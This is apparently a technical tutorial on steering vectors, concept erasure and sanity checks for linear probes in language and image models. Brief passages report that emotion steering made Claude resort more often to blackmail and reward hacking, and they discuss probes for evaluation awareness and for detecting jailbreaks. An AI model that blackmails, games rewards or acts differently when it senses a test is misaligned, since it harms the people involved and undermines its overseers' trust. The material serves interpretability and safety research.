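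A difference in tasks may explain why Billa advises steering at late layers even though layer 13 worked in Llama 2. A late layer is close to the output, so a vector added there can raise the probability of one word almost directly. A trait such as patience affects how the model interprets a question, so the vector may have to be added earlier for later layers to use it. Nobody has yet tested Billa's measure systematically on answers longer than one token.

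### AxBench

Most people who want to change a model's behavior do it by prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two sizes of Gemma 2. Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, which worked the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. The negative examples were Gemma's normal answers.

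The comparison included sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of many thousands. They learn these directions without labels, and a language model then describes what each one seems to represent. Anyone who wants to steer towards a concept can search the descriptions for a matching direction.

Wu and colleagues tested whether each method could detect the concept in new text and get Gemma to include it in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down sharply, and a single 0 makes it 0. For each concept and steering method, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths using half of the instructions, then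 scored it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

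The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means scores more than twice as high on steering. This fits the argument about weights that cancel noise. Similarly, in the two rows for sparse autoencoders, using the labelled examples to choose the direction that best detects the concept raises the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but does not improve steering.

A classifier that only counts words detects the concepts with an AUROC of 0.914, so the detection test was fairly easy and the small differences near the top of that column don't mean much. The differences in steering are much larger. Prompting did best on average, and its lead grew with model size as its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one. The difference of means worked better at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, scoring about 0.3 there and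 0.16 to 0.18 at the later layer.

Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 also adds a single vector per concept. Training adjusts the vector so that it makes the model more likely to write the positive examples and also detects the concept. ReFT-r1 scores 0.543, so there are much better steering vectors than the difference of means, but finding them requires training through the whole model.

Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because of how their directions were described. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from a public list of automatic descriptions, which often name a particular word when the direction represents something broader. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this made the comparison unfair. After using labelled data to select and describe the directions, they got sparse autoencoders to perform nearly as well on AxBench as fine-tuning with LoRA. This suggests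 that the directions were better than their original scores implied. However, this approach requires labels, and part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they needed none.

### Vectors built from stories

Multiple-choice questions suit opinions and preferences but are awkward for conveying emotions. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used short stories to find directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding these vectors changed the model's preferences and made blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) more frequent.

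van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the extraction on two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. They had a model write nine stories for each emotion without naming it, and averaged the activations over the stories. They also took 40 neutral stories, found the directions along which these varied most, and removed those directions from each emotion's average. This replaces the subtraction of an opposite, which many emotions don't have.

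The strongest direction among the 171 vectors correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Across layers, the correlation peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 reported for Claude. Choosing the best layer inflates the Apertus and Gemma figures somewhat. In Gemma, the correlation was highest at layer 16 and nearly zero by layer 18 with one set of stories. In Apertus, it appeared only in the second half of the model. The direction for pleasantness also changed from layer to layer, so a vector from one layer may not work at another.

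The second-strongest direction should reflect how intense or calm an emotion is. Across the models van der Ben and colleagues examined, it correlated with people's ratings at up to 0.45 when Gemma had written the stories, but at no more than 0.21 when Apertus had. They didn't steer with the vectors, so only the Claude study shows that emotion vectors affect behaviour.

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) extended the approach to 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, or solving a problem and only appearing to. For each pair, a person wrote one sentence describing the contrast, and a language model generated a setting and two stories in it, one for each side. This produced about two million stories across five languages, ten genres and two generating models, and cost roughly $500. The vector for a pair is the difference of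 means between its two sets of 1,000 stories, excluding the first 50 tokens of each story.

The team also measured how many stories a vector needs:

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

Eight stories make a fairly good classifier, but a different eight would give a considerably different vector. Steering adds the whole vector to the model's activations, including whatever is specific to those eight stories, so it needs more examples than classification does. The emotion vectors, each made from nine stories, are probably noisy for the same reason, which could explain some of the variation between layers and between sets of stories.

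Scherbakov and colleagues tested steering on 24 neutral prompts per pair, using a score adapted from AxBench. With the best layer and strength for each model, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen3 8B, 1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B. In one example, they asked Qwen to argue that it was better than similar systems. It offered to describe what it could and couldn't do when steered towards honesty about its limits, and called itself "the ultimate genius" when steered the other way.

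These scores are far above the 0.239 for the difference of means in AxBench, but the tests are hard to compare. Each prompt here was about the concept's theme, so an answer could express the concept and still be relevant. In AxBench, the model had to work the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer about something else. The vectors here may well be better too, since they were computed from 2,000 matched stories instead of 144 examples.

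### How strongly to steer

In AxBench, increasing the steering strength lowered the instruction-following rating for every method. The rating for how well the answers expressed the concept mostly kept rising at later layers, but at earlier layers it rose and then fell.

Part of the reason is that a language model rescales its activations before each layer uses them. Suppose an activation has length 1 and we add a vector of length α at right angles to it. Rescaling the sum to length 1 shrinks the original activation to 1/√(1 + α²) of its former size, which is 99.5% for α = 0.1, 89% for α = 0.5 and 45% for α = 2. At α = 2, the parts of the activation that represent grammar, the topic and the user's question all shrink by more than half, even though the steering vector doesn't point along any of them.

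Scherbakov and colleagues set the steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at each layer, trying 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. This makes a given setting roughly comparable across layers and models, whereas a raw multiplier that suits one layer could be too strong for another.

The choice of layer also affects how much steering disrupts unrelated predictions for a given effect. Billa divided the increase in the target word's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic in Gemma 2 2B, this ratio was 0.84 at the layer with the highest accessibility and 0.094 at the middle layer.

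Multiple-choice tests like those of Tan and colleagues can't detect a loss of fluency, because they compare only the scores of two answers. A vector could do very well on them and still make the model write gibberish in a longer reply. Anyone steering free text should choose the steering strength by reading or rating whole answers, including answers to prompts where the concept isn't supposed to appear.

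## Removing a concept by deleting its direction

Steering adds the same vector to every activation. Deleting a direction instead subtracts a different amount from each item, just enough to bring its score along the direction to zero. For a direction w, the edited embedding is

x′ = x − (x·w / |w|²) w

This operation, called projection, moves each point straight onto the line, plane or hyperplane that passes through the origin at right angles to w.

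In the film-review example, w was (3, −1), with a squared length of 10. The favourable review at (3, 1) scores 8, so we subtract 8/10 × (3, −1) and get (0.6, 1.8). The hostile review at (0, 2) scores −2 and moves to the same point. The other two reviews, at (5, 3) and (2, 4), both move to (1.4, 4.2). Each point now holds one favourable and one hostile review, so no classifier, linear or not, can tell the two apart.

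Deletion therefore also tests whether a difference vector captures everything the embeddings contain about a concept. If it does, a new classifier trained on what remains should do no better than guessing. The film reviews pass this test because each favourable review differs from a hostile one by exactly w, which rarely happens in real embeddings.

### The gender direction

The best-known use of deletion is an attempt to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took word2vec vectors trained on Google News and computed the difference between the vectors in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". They used the first principal component of these differences, which accounted for most of the variance, as the gender direction. They deleted it from the vectors of words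 that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled those vectors to length 1. They also adjusted gendered pairs so that "babysit", for example, would be as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

After this, every neutral word scores zero along the gender direction, but only because the procedure sets the score to zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the old associations had survived elsewhere. They left out explicitly gendered words, ranked the rest by their original scores along he − she, and tried to recover each word's original lean from the edited vectors:

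| Test | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a trained classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Accuracy of two clusters found without labels | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correlation between a word's original score and its share of male-leaning neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |

After the deletion, "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg clustered the 1,000 words with the strongest gender lean. They also trained a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 of the 5,000 words with the strongest lean. They tested it on the other 4,000, where guessing would get 50%.

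The gender direction makes up only a small part of each word vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the vectors for 327 occupations had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. Deleting a component of that size leaves 99.7% of a vector's length, so most distances between words barely change.

Gonen and Goldberg ran the same tests on a version of GloVe whose training concentrates gender in one coordinate, which users can then drop. The classifier was 96.53% accurate on this version, compared with 98.65% on ordinary GloVe.

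Some of the clustering that remains after the direction is deleted reflects topic as well as gender. The male-leaning words included "rookie", "training camp" and "teammates", which would cluster together anyway because they are about sport. But a classifier that uses the vectors to sort job applications could still favour men by scoring such words highly.

The curved classifier only partly explains why the test failed. The clustering method assigns each word to the nearer of two averages, which is a linear rule with a flat boundary, and it still separated the words with 92.5% accuracy. Bolukbasi and colleagues had built their direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", and deleting it did not remove the difference between the average male-leaning word and the average female-leaning one.

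### The equal-means theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if an edit gives every class the same average embedding, no linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction, under any convex loss. They also proved the converse, that any edit that defeats linear classifiers in this sense must make the class averages equal.

One half of the proof uses the fact, from Belrose's argument for steering, that replacing each prediction with its class average can't increase a convex loss. If the classes have the same average embedding, this replacement makes all the predictions the same number, so a constant does at least as well as the original predictions. The other half covers the case where the averages differ. If a logistic regression starts from the best constant, with w at zero, its loss falls fastest in the direction m₊ − m₋, as shown earlier, so moving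 w slightly in that direction beats the constant.

With two classes, a linear edit must therefore delete the difference of means, and deleting it is enough, whereas deleting the direction of a classifier's weights generally is not. In the earlier example with correlated coordinates, the class averages were (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the discriminant direction was (1, −0.8). Deleting that direction leaves the averages at about (0.39, 0.49) and (−0.39, −0.49), and a new linear classifier is still 68% accurate. Deleting the difference of means leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes.

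An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier, removes the directions given by its weights from the activations, and repeats. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations, 20 rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Equalising the average activation across the parts of speech removed only 17 dimensions.

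### Changing as little as possible

An ordinary projection can change the embeddings more than necessary. LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, equalises the averages with the smallest possible mean squared change. Writing δ for m₊ − m₋, μ for the overall average and Σ for the covariance of all the embeddings, its formula for two classes reduces to

x′ = x − [δ·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ

LEACE moves each item along the difference of means, by an amount that depends on the item's discriminant score. In the correlated example, the first coordinate was praise plus 0.8 times informality, and the second was informality alone. Ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to zero, while LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second, which removes the praise and keeps the informality. The mean squared change is 2 with ordinary projection and 1.36 with LEACE.

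This matters when the rest of the system stays fixed, as a language model's later layers do. It doesn't help someone who trains a new linear classifier without a penalty. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a classifier makes identical predictions after any edit that discards the same direction.

Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies and measured how well a linear classifier could still identify each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap in recall between women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, even though the average embeddings of women and men were the same.

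"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" also tests how much language models rely on parts of speech, by removing that information from the input to every layer. Removing it with LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. A cruder method that ignores correlations raised it to 3.24, so the apparent importance of a concept depends on how one removes it. In Pythia 12B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 obtained by predicting each token from its overall frequency, so the edit probably disrupted much more than grammar.

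### Four clusters with equal means

Embeddings can still encode a concept when its two classes have the same average. For example, a dataset might have four equally large clusters at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with an item labeled positive if the product of its coordinates is positive. The first two clusters are then positive and the other two negative. Both classes average (0, 0), so there is no difference of means to delete, but the nonlinear rule x₁x₂ > 0 still classifies every item correctly.

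A straight line can also classify more accurately than guessing. The rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 accepts the cluster at (1, 1) and rejects the other three, which is correct for three of the four clusters. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns loss, not accuracy. A logistic regression with the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives the cluster at (−1, −1) a score of −3, so it misclassifies that cluster with high confidence. Its average loss is 1.00, compared with 0.69 for giving every item a probability of one half.

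He and colleagues note that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score either. For example, positives that score 1, 1 and −2 have the same average as negatives that all score 0, but the positive scores higher in two-thirds of the positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.67.

A logistic regression fitted to the same data as LEACE gives every item the same score, so its AUROC is always 0.5 and doesn't show whether other classifiers can recover the concept. He et al. therefore tested new classifiers on new photographs. For 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they deleted one attribute of each pair from the embeddings of four image models. Linear classifiers recovered the deleted attribute with an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

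Text embeddings have the same weakness. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to remove gender from embeddings of biographies, and race (inferred from dialect) from embeddings of tweets. In their main comparisons on BERT, nonlinear classifiers still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method. Their own method, which trains a series of networks to reduce any statistical dependence on the concept, brought those classifiers close to chance. How much other useful information was lost depended on the embeddings and the available labels. Removing gender lowered profession accuracy only mildly with DeepSeek 7B embeddings and profession labels to guide the edit, but the loss was larger with BERT.

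Another approach still uses projection but deletes more directions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) chooses the directions so that the whole distributions of the classes match, not just their averages. In the four-cluster example, deleting the second coordinate achieves this, because both classes are then split evenly between 1 and −1. Deleting the diagonal (1, 1) instead would move the positives to the centre and leave the negatives on either side, so the distributions would still differ. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no number of directions is best for every purpose, because deleting more of them also removes more unrelated information.

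A single direction probably can't capture image backgrounds either. Zaazou and Thomas retrained the image network instead of deleting a direction. Its training targets were averaged object embeddings. When they replaced these with one random vector for water birds and another for land birds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was still 90.2% on similar synthetic images, but it fell as low as 11.7% on real-world tests. The network had learned to ignore the backgrounds but had lost much of its information about the objects.

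### Concepts that overlap with the task

Concept directions often overlap, so deleting one can damage another. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, computed vectors for "male" and "female" by adding each word to prompts about ten professions and averaging the changes in the text embedding. The two vectors correlated positively, perhaps because both words describe a person. Deleting the "female" vector would therefore also remove part of the "male" one. Subtracting one vector from the other before deleting anything avoids this.

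The overlap is harder to avoid when the concept and the task are correlated in the data. Suppose a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube because that would reveal past treatment. In the 19,237 X-rays that He and colleagues used, 88% of the images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

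A score that is 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. When the two groups have the same average embedding, no linear score can have different averages for them. Any linear score that still separates the diagnoses on average must therefore also vary with the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The recall gap in the biographies may have returned for a similar reason, since gender and profession are also associated.

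He and colleagues compared LEACE with a version that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

| What the classifier detects | Original | LEACE | LEACE within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
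| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE harmed detection of treated patients most. The linear classifier's AUROC for distinguishing them from people with neither a tube nor pneumothorax fell from 0.95 to 0.61, while its AUROC for untreated pneumothorax fell from 0.89 to 0.81. The version that works within diagnoses avoided most of this loss and hid the tube about equally well from someone who already knew the diagnosis. By design, it leaves the tube's presence partly predictable from the diagnosis.

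Another method subtracts the overall difference of means from the embedding of every image with a tube, but this made the tube easier to detect. Part of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting it moves images with a tube away from images without one that have the same diagnosis. Across three image models, a small neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within diagnoses rose by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the unedited embeddings.

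Editing within diagnoses needs enough examples of every combination of diagnosis and concept, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. It is also worthwhile only when the task and the concept are strongly associated. Most of the CelebA pairs were not strongly associated, and for those the improvement over ordinary LEACE was small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

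## Testing a direction before relying on it

A direction can score well because it captures the intended concept, or because of luck, differences in length or format between the classes, or an unusually easy test set. The first checks below need only the original labelled examples, and the last ones need data from where the classifier will run.

| Check | Failure it exposes | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
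| Shuffle the labels and repeat every step | Choosing settings on the test data | Test AUROC clearly above 0.5 |
| Give each recurring word or author a random label | Recognising words or authors | Accuracy close to that on the real labels |
| Classify by length or word counts alone | Classes that differ in wording | A score close to the direction's |
| Swap the format between the classes | A direction that tracks format | Predictions that follow the format |
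| Rebuild the direction from separate halves of the data | Too few examples | Two directions that rank items differently |
| Compare with random directions | Classes that almost any direction separates | Random directions that do about as well |
| Score a sample from the place of use | A threshold that doesn't fit the new data | Far more flagged items than plausible positives |

### Random labels

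A perfect score on the training examples can be meaningless. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a hyperplane can divide a set of points into two classes. For m points in n dimensions and a hyperplane through the origin, the number is

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the theorem in this form. It assumes that the points are in general position, which means that no n or fewer of them are linearly dependent. If m is no larger than n, the sum equals 2^m, the number of ways to label m points with two labels. A hyperplane can therefore separate 1,000 such points in 3,072 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels.

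Dividing the count by 2^m gives the chance that random labels are separable. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that, with many dimensions, this chance drops almost like a step as the number of points grows. In 3,072 dimensions, it is 97% for 6,000 points, 50% for 6,144 and about 2% for 6,300.

A difference of means is less flexible, but it also fits noise. With random labels and n examples per class, the mean training scores of the two classes differ by about √(2D/n) standard deviations, where D is the effective number of directions in which the data vary. With 500 examples per class and D = 3,072, the training AUROC is 0.99. If the coordinates are so strongly correlated that D is only 50, the training AUROC is 0.62.

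Testing on new examples removes this illusion, provided they play no part in building the classifier. We can check that they don't by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and settings. The test AUROC should then be about 0.5. Suppose someone picks the best of 32 layers by its accuracy on 100 test items. With shuffled labels, the best layer would average about 60% accuracy instead of 50% if the layers' results were independent, which would show that the test items influenced the choice of layer.

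Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to test whether a probe merely recognises words. They gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could predict the labels in new sentences only by memorising which label belonged to which word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6%, while the real score barely changed, at 97.2%.

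*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a lookup table with no learned weights can solve them for every word in the training data. Another criticism comes from *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which found that control task accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights, so that accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

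A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the property it was trained to find. If every complaint in a dataset is long and every other letter is short, a probe that measures length would be nearly perfect on the real labels and no better than guessing on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it would not detect complaints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a standard baseline, but it goes too far in taking a high value as a sign that the activations encode the property.

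The method also works for documents. We can randomly give each customer one of two labels, train on some of their letters and test on the others. If accuracy is well above 50%, the classifier can recognise customers, so all of a customer's letters should go in either the training data or the test data.

### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with two reference scores. The floor is what a simple description of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The probe's result is then

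(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the probe adds nothing to the simple description, and 1 means it recovers everything that can be inferred from the input. Garg applied this measure to several published probes. For text, the simple description was a set of counts of short sequences of letters or words. For Othello, it was a record of who placed each disc, ignoring any later changes of colour.

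| Probe | Floor | Probe's accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello pieces as black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello pieces as the current player's or the opponent's | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons, tested on Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| A chatbot user's age, gender, education and status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Too little room to tell |

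An accuracy of 0.74 on the board is below the floor, even though each square has three possible states. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes do very well when trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish, where wording learned from the first dataset doesn't help. When training and test statements both came from the number comparisons, the floor was 0.97 to 0.99, so a high score there would mean little.

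The conversations used for the user-attribute probes came from role-play written to reveal each attribute, so the words alone are nearly enough to identify it. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users. When word counts alone are this accurate, they are probably the better choice for someone who only needs a classifier, because they take less compute and are easier to inspect.

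A ceiling helps to interpret a drop in a probe's score on new data. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. On a new kind of data, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range from floor to ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data, so its score fell because the new data contained less information.

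Garg could calculate those ceilings exactly because the data were artificial. For the published language-model probes, the ceiling was set at 1, which can only understate the share recovered. The floor depends on the baseline, so a better text classifier would raise it.

### Length, format and source

Word-count baselines are easy to build. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes four, which use single words, single words plus pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and text length in characters. The first three count how often each feature occurs, give rare features more weight, and fit a logistic regression. If length alone has an AUROC of 0.9, the examples need rebuilding before any other test is worth running.

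*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compared such a baseline with probes transferred from one language model to two others without new labels. The figures are AUROCs, and jailbreaking means trying to get past a model's safeguards:

| Concept | Word counts | Probe moved to Qwen 3B | Probe moved to Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
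| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.932 | 0.669 |

Unlike the transferred probes, the word-count classifier had labelled examples from each dataset, which gave it an advantage. The probes still did better on sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" are hard to classify by counting words. Word counts were almost perfect on jailbreaking, so that dataset is a poor test of whether activations help. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a clearer success, with an attention probe that did significantly better than word counts on the paper's evaluation datasets.

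In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers using counts of short word sequences detected malicious requests almost as well as probes did. They then had a language model replace the harmful part of each request, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of the harmless versions as malicious. Rephrasing the harmless versions mostly fixed this, which suggests that the probes had learned how malicious requests in these datasets are usually phrased.

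A baseline can also reveal when words alone are enough to pass a test that should require more. An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the professor helped the student" from "the student helped the professor". Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, therefore required such averages to score no better than chance on their tests. This requirement was justified because, in an earlier study by other researchers, averaged word vectors had answered yes-or-no questions about word order with 70% accuracy. The averages must have benefited from general patterns in English, such as which words usually come first.

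Contrast pairs matched for topic, length and format prevent many of these problems. The word-count baseline is worth running on the pairs too, because a writer who adds "honestly" to every truthful answer creates a new confound. Both texts in a pair should go in the training set or both in the test set, so that the test uses new topics.

If a confound is already in the data, swapping it between the classes shows how much it matters. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this with probes meant to detect whether a language model is processing a test or an ordinary request. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained one on 1,076 prompts of each kind, matched for length, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. She then had another model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice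 questions or structured word problems. The table gives the share of prompts that the probe classified as tests:

| Prompts | Intended answer | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual dialogue from a test dataset | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

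The first probe classified requests by their format almost every time. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect on its output, so formality wasn't the cause.

Devbunova interprets the last column as evidence that a probe can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use once format no longer reveals which is which. This evidence is weak because all four kinds of prompt appear in both the training and the test data, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources instead. Neither probe flagged any prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, which are also tests. A fairer trial would evaluate the probe on whole sources left out of training.

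Sometimes the examples for each label come from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three separate benchmarks. A probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and a test with 5,000 label shuffles ruled out chance. After they used regression to remove the source, the number of answer options and the response length from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing.

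The drop in accuracy doesn't support their conclusion that format explains the entire separation. Removing the source gives the three benchmarks nearly the same average activation, and by the equal-means theorem, no linear classifier can do better than a constant prediction when the averages are equal. Accuracy would have fallen just as far if the model had represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. Testing whether the model represents them requires examples of each type from every source.

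### Two halves of the data

The next check is whether different examples give the same direction. We can split the labelled data into two halves at random, compute a direction from each and take their cosine similarity, c. For a difference of means, the direction from all the data then has a cosine of about

√(2c / (1 + c))

with the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give. If c is 0.6, this is 0.87. Repeating the split with several random seeds shows how much c itself varies. Both halves share any confound in the data, so a high value doesn't mean the direction measures the right thing.

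The two sets of examples must not overlap, because shared examples raise the cosine between their vectors. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun tested stability by comparing vectors from subsets of his 500 pairs with the vector from all 500. Even if the differences were pure noise, a vector from 150 pairs would have a cosine of √(150/500) ≈ 0.55 with the full one. The cosine he measured, 0.95, corresponds to about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150, which is still good.

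Rewording the prompts is a stricter test than drawing new examples. In Braun's work, different prompt formats produced different vectors. Their average effects were similar, but their effects on individual questions agreed much less and were sometimes negatively correlated.

Two different directions can classify examples similarly if they differ only in coordinates that hardly vary across the data. In the earlier example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) had a cosine of −0.8, but their scores largely agreed. Such directions can classify about equally well, but adding them to a model's activations could have different effects.

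The other possibility is that the data contain two separate signals. Suppose two coordinates each average 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and each is 84.1% accurate, but they disagree on 27% of items. If one coordinate reflects the length of the text, only the other will keep working when lengths change. Comparing scores item by item distinguishes this case from the previous one. Adding the two scores raises accuracy to 92.1% as long as both signals remain predictive.

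### Random directions

A direction should also do better than one drawn at random. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested random directions in six models on the same task as Devbunova, telling tests from ordinary use. The random directions had an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer, while the trained directions reached at least 0.7. Random directions would average 0.5 even if many of them separated the two classes well, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3 and both versions are equally likely to be drawn. The comparison therefore depends on the spread of the random directions' scores, which was small here.

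The expected spread of AUROCs across random directions depends on the distance between the class averages, |Δ|, and the typical distance R of an item from its own class average. If |Δ| equals R, about a third of random directions have an AUROC above 0.76 or below 0.24. If |Δ| is a quarter of R, about two-thirds have an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57. A wide spread means the classes differ so much that almost any direction partly separates them, which often happens when they come from different sources. Directions computed from shuffled labels are a harder comparison because they tend to follow the directions in which the data vary most.

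For steering, the random vectors must have the same length as the real one, because any large enough push changes what a model writes. If k of N random vectors do at least as well as the real vector, a simple estimate of the p-value is

(k + 1) / (N + 1)

Sahoo and colleagues tried to change a model's type of reasoning with a difference-of-means vector and compared its effect with that of 20 random vectors. Five of the random vectors did at least as well (p = 0.286). They take this as confirmation that the direction has no role in the model's reasoning, but with only 20 random vectors, the lowest possible p-value was 1/21 ≈ 0.048. With 999, it would be 0.001.

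Been Kim and colleagues built a significance test into their 2018 method for explaining image classifiers. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for striped images from those for random images. Its weights form a concept activation vector.
2. Measure the share of zebra photographs for which a small step along this vector raises the network's zebra score.
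3. Repeat both steps many times, typically 500, with a new set of random images each time.
4. Use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average share differs from 0.5.

A direction that depends on which random images were in the set will give shares scattered around 0.5 and fail the test. But with 500 repetitions, an average share of 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would be significant at the usual 5% level, even though the effect is too small to matter. The striped images are also the same in every repetition, so if they all have green backgrounds, every vector may encode green as well as stripes.

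### Rare positives and thresholds

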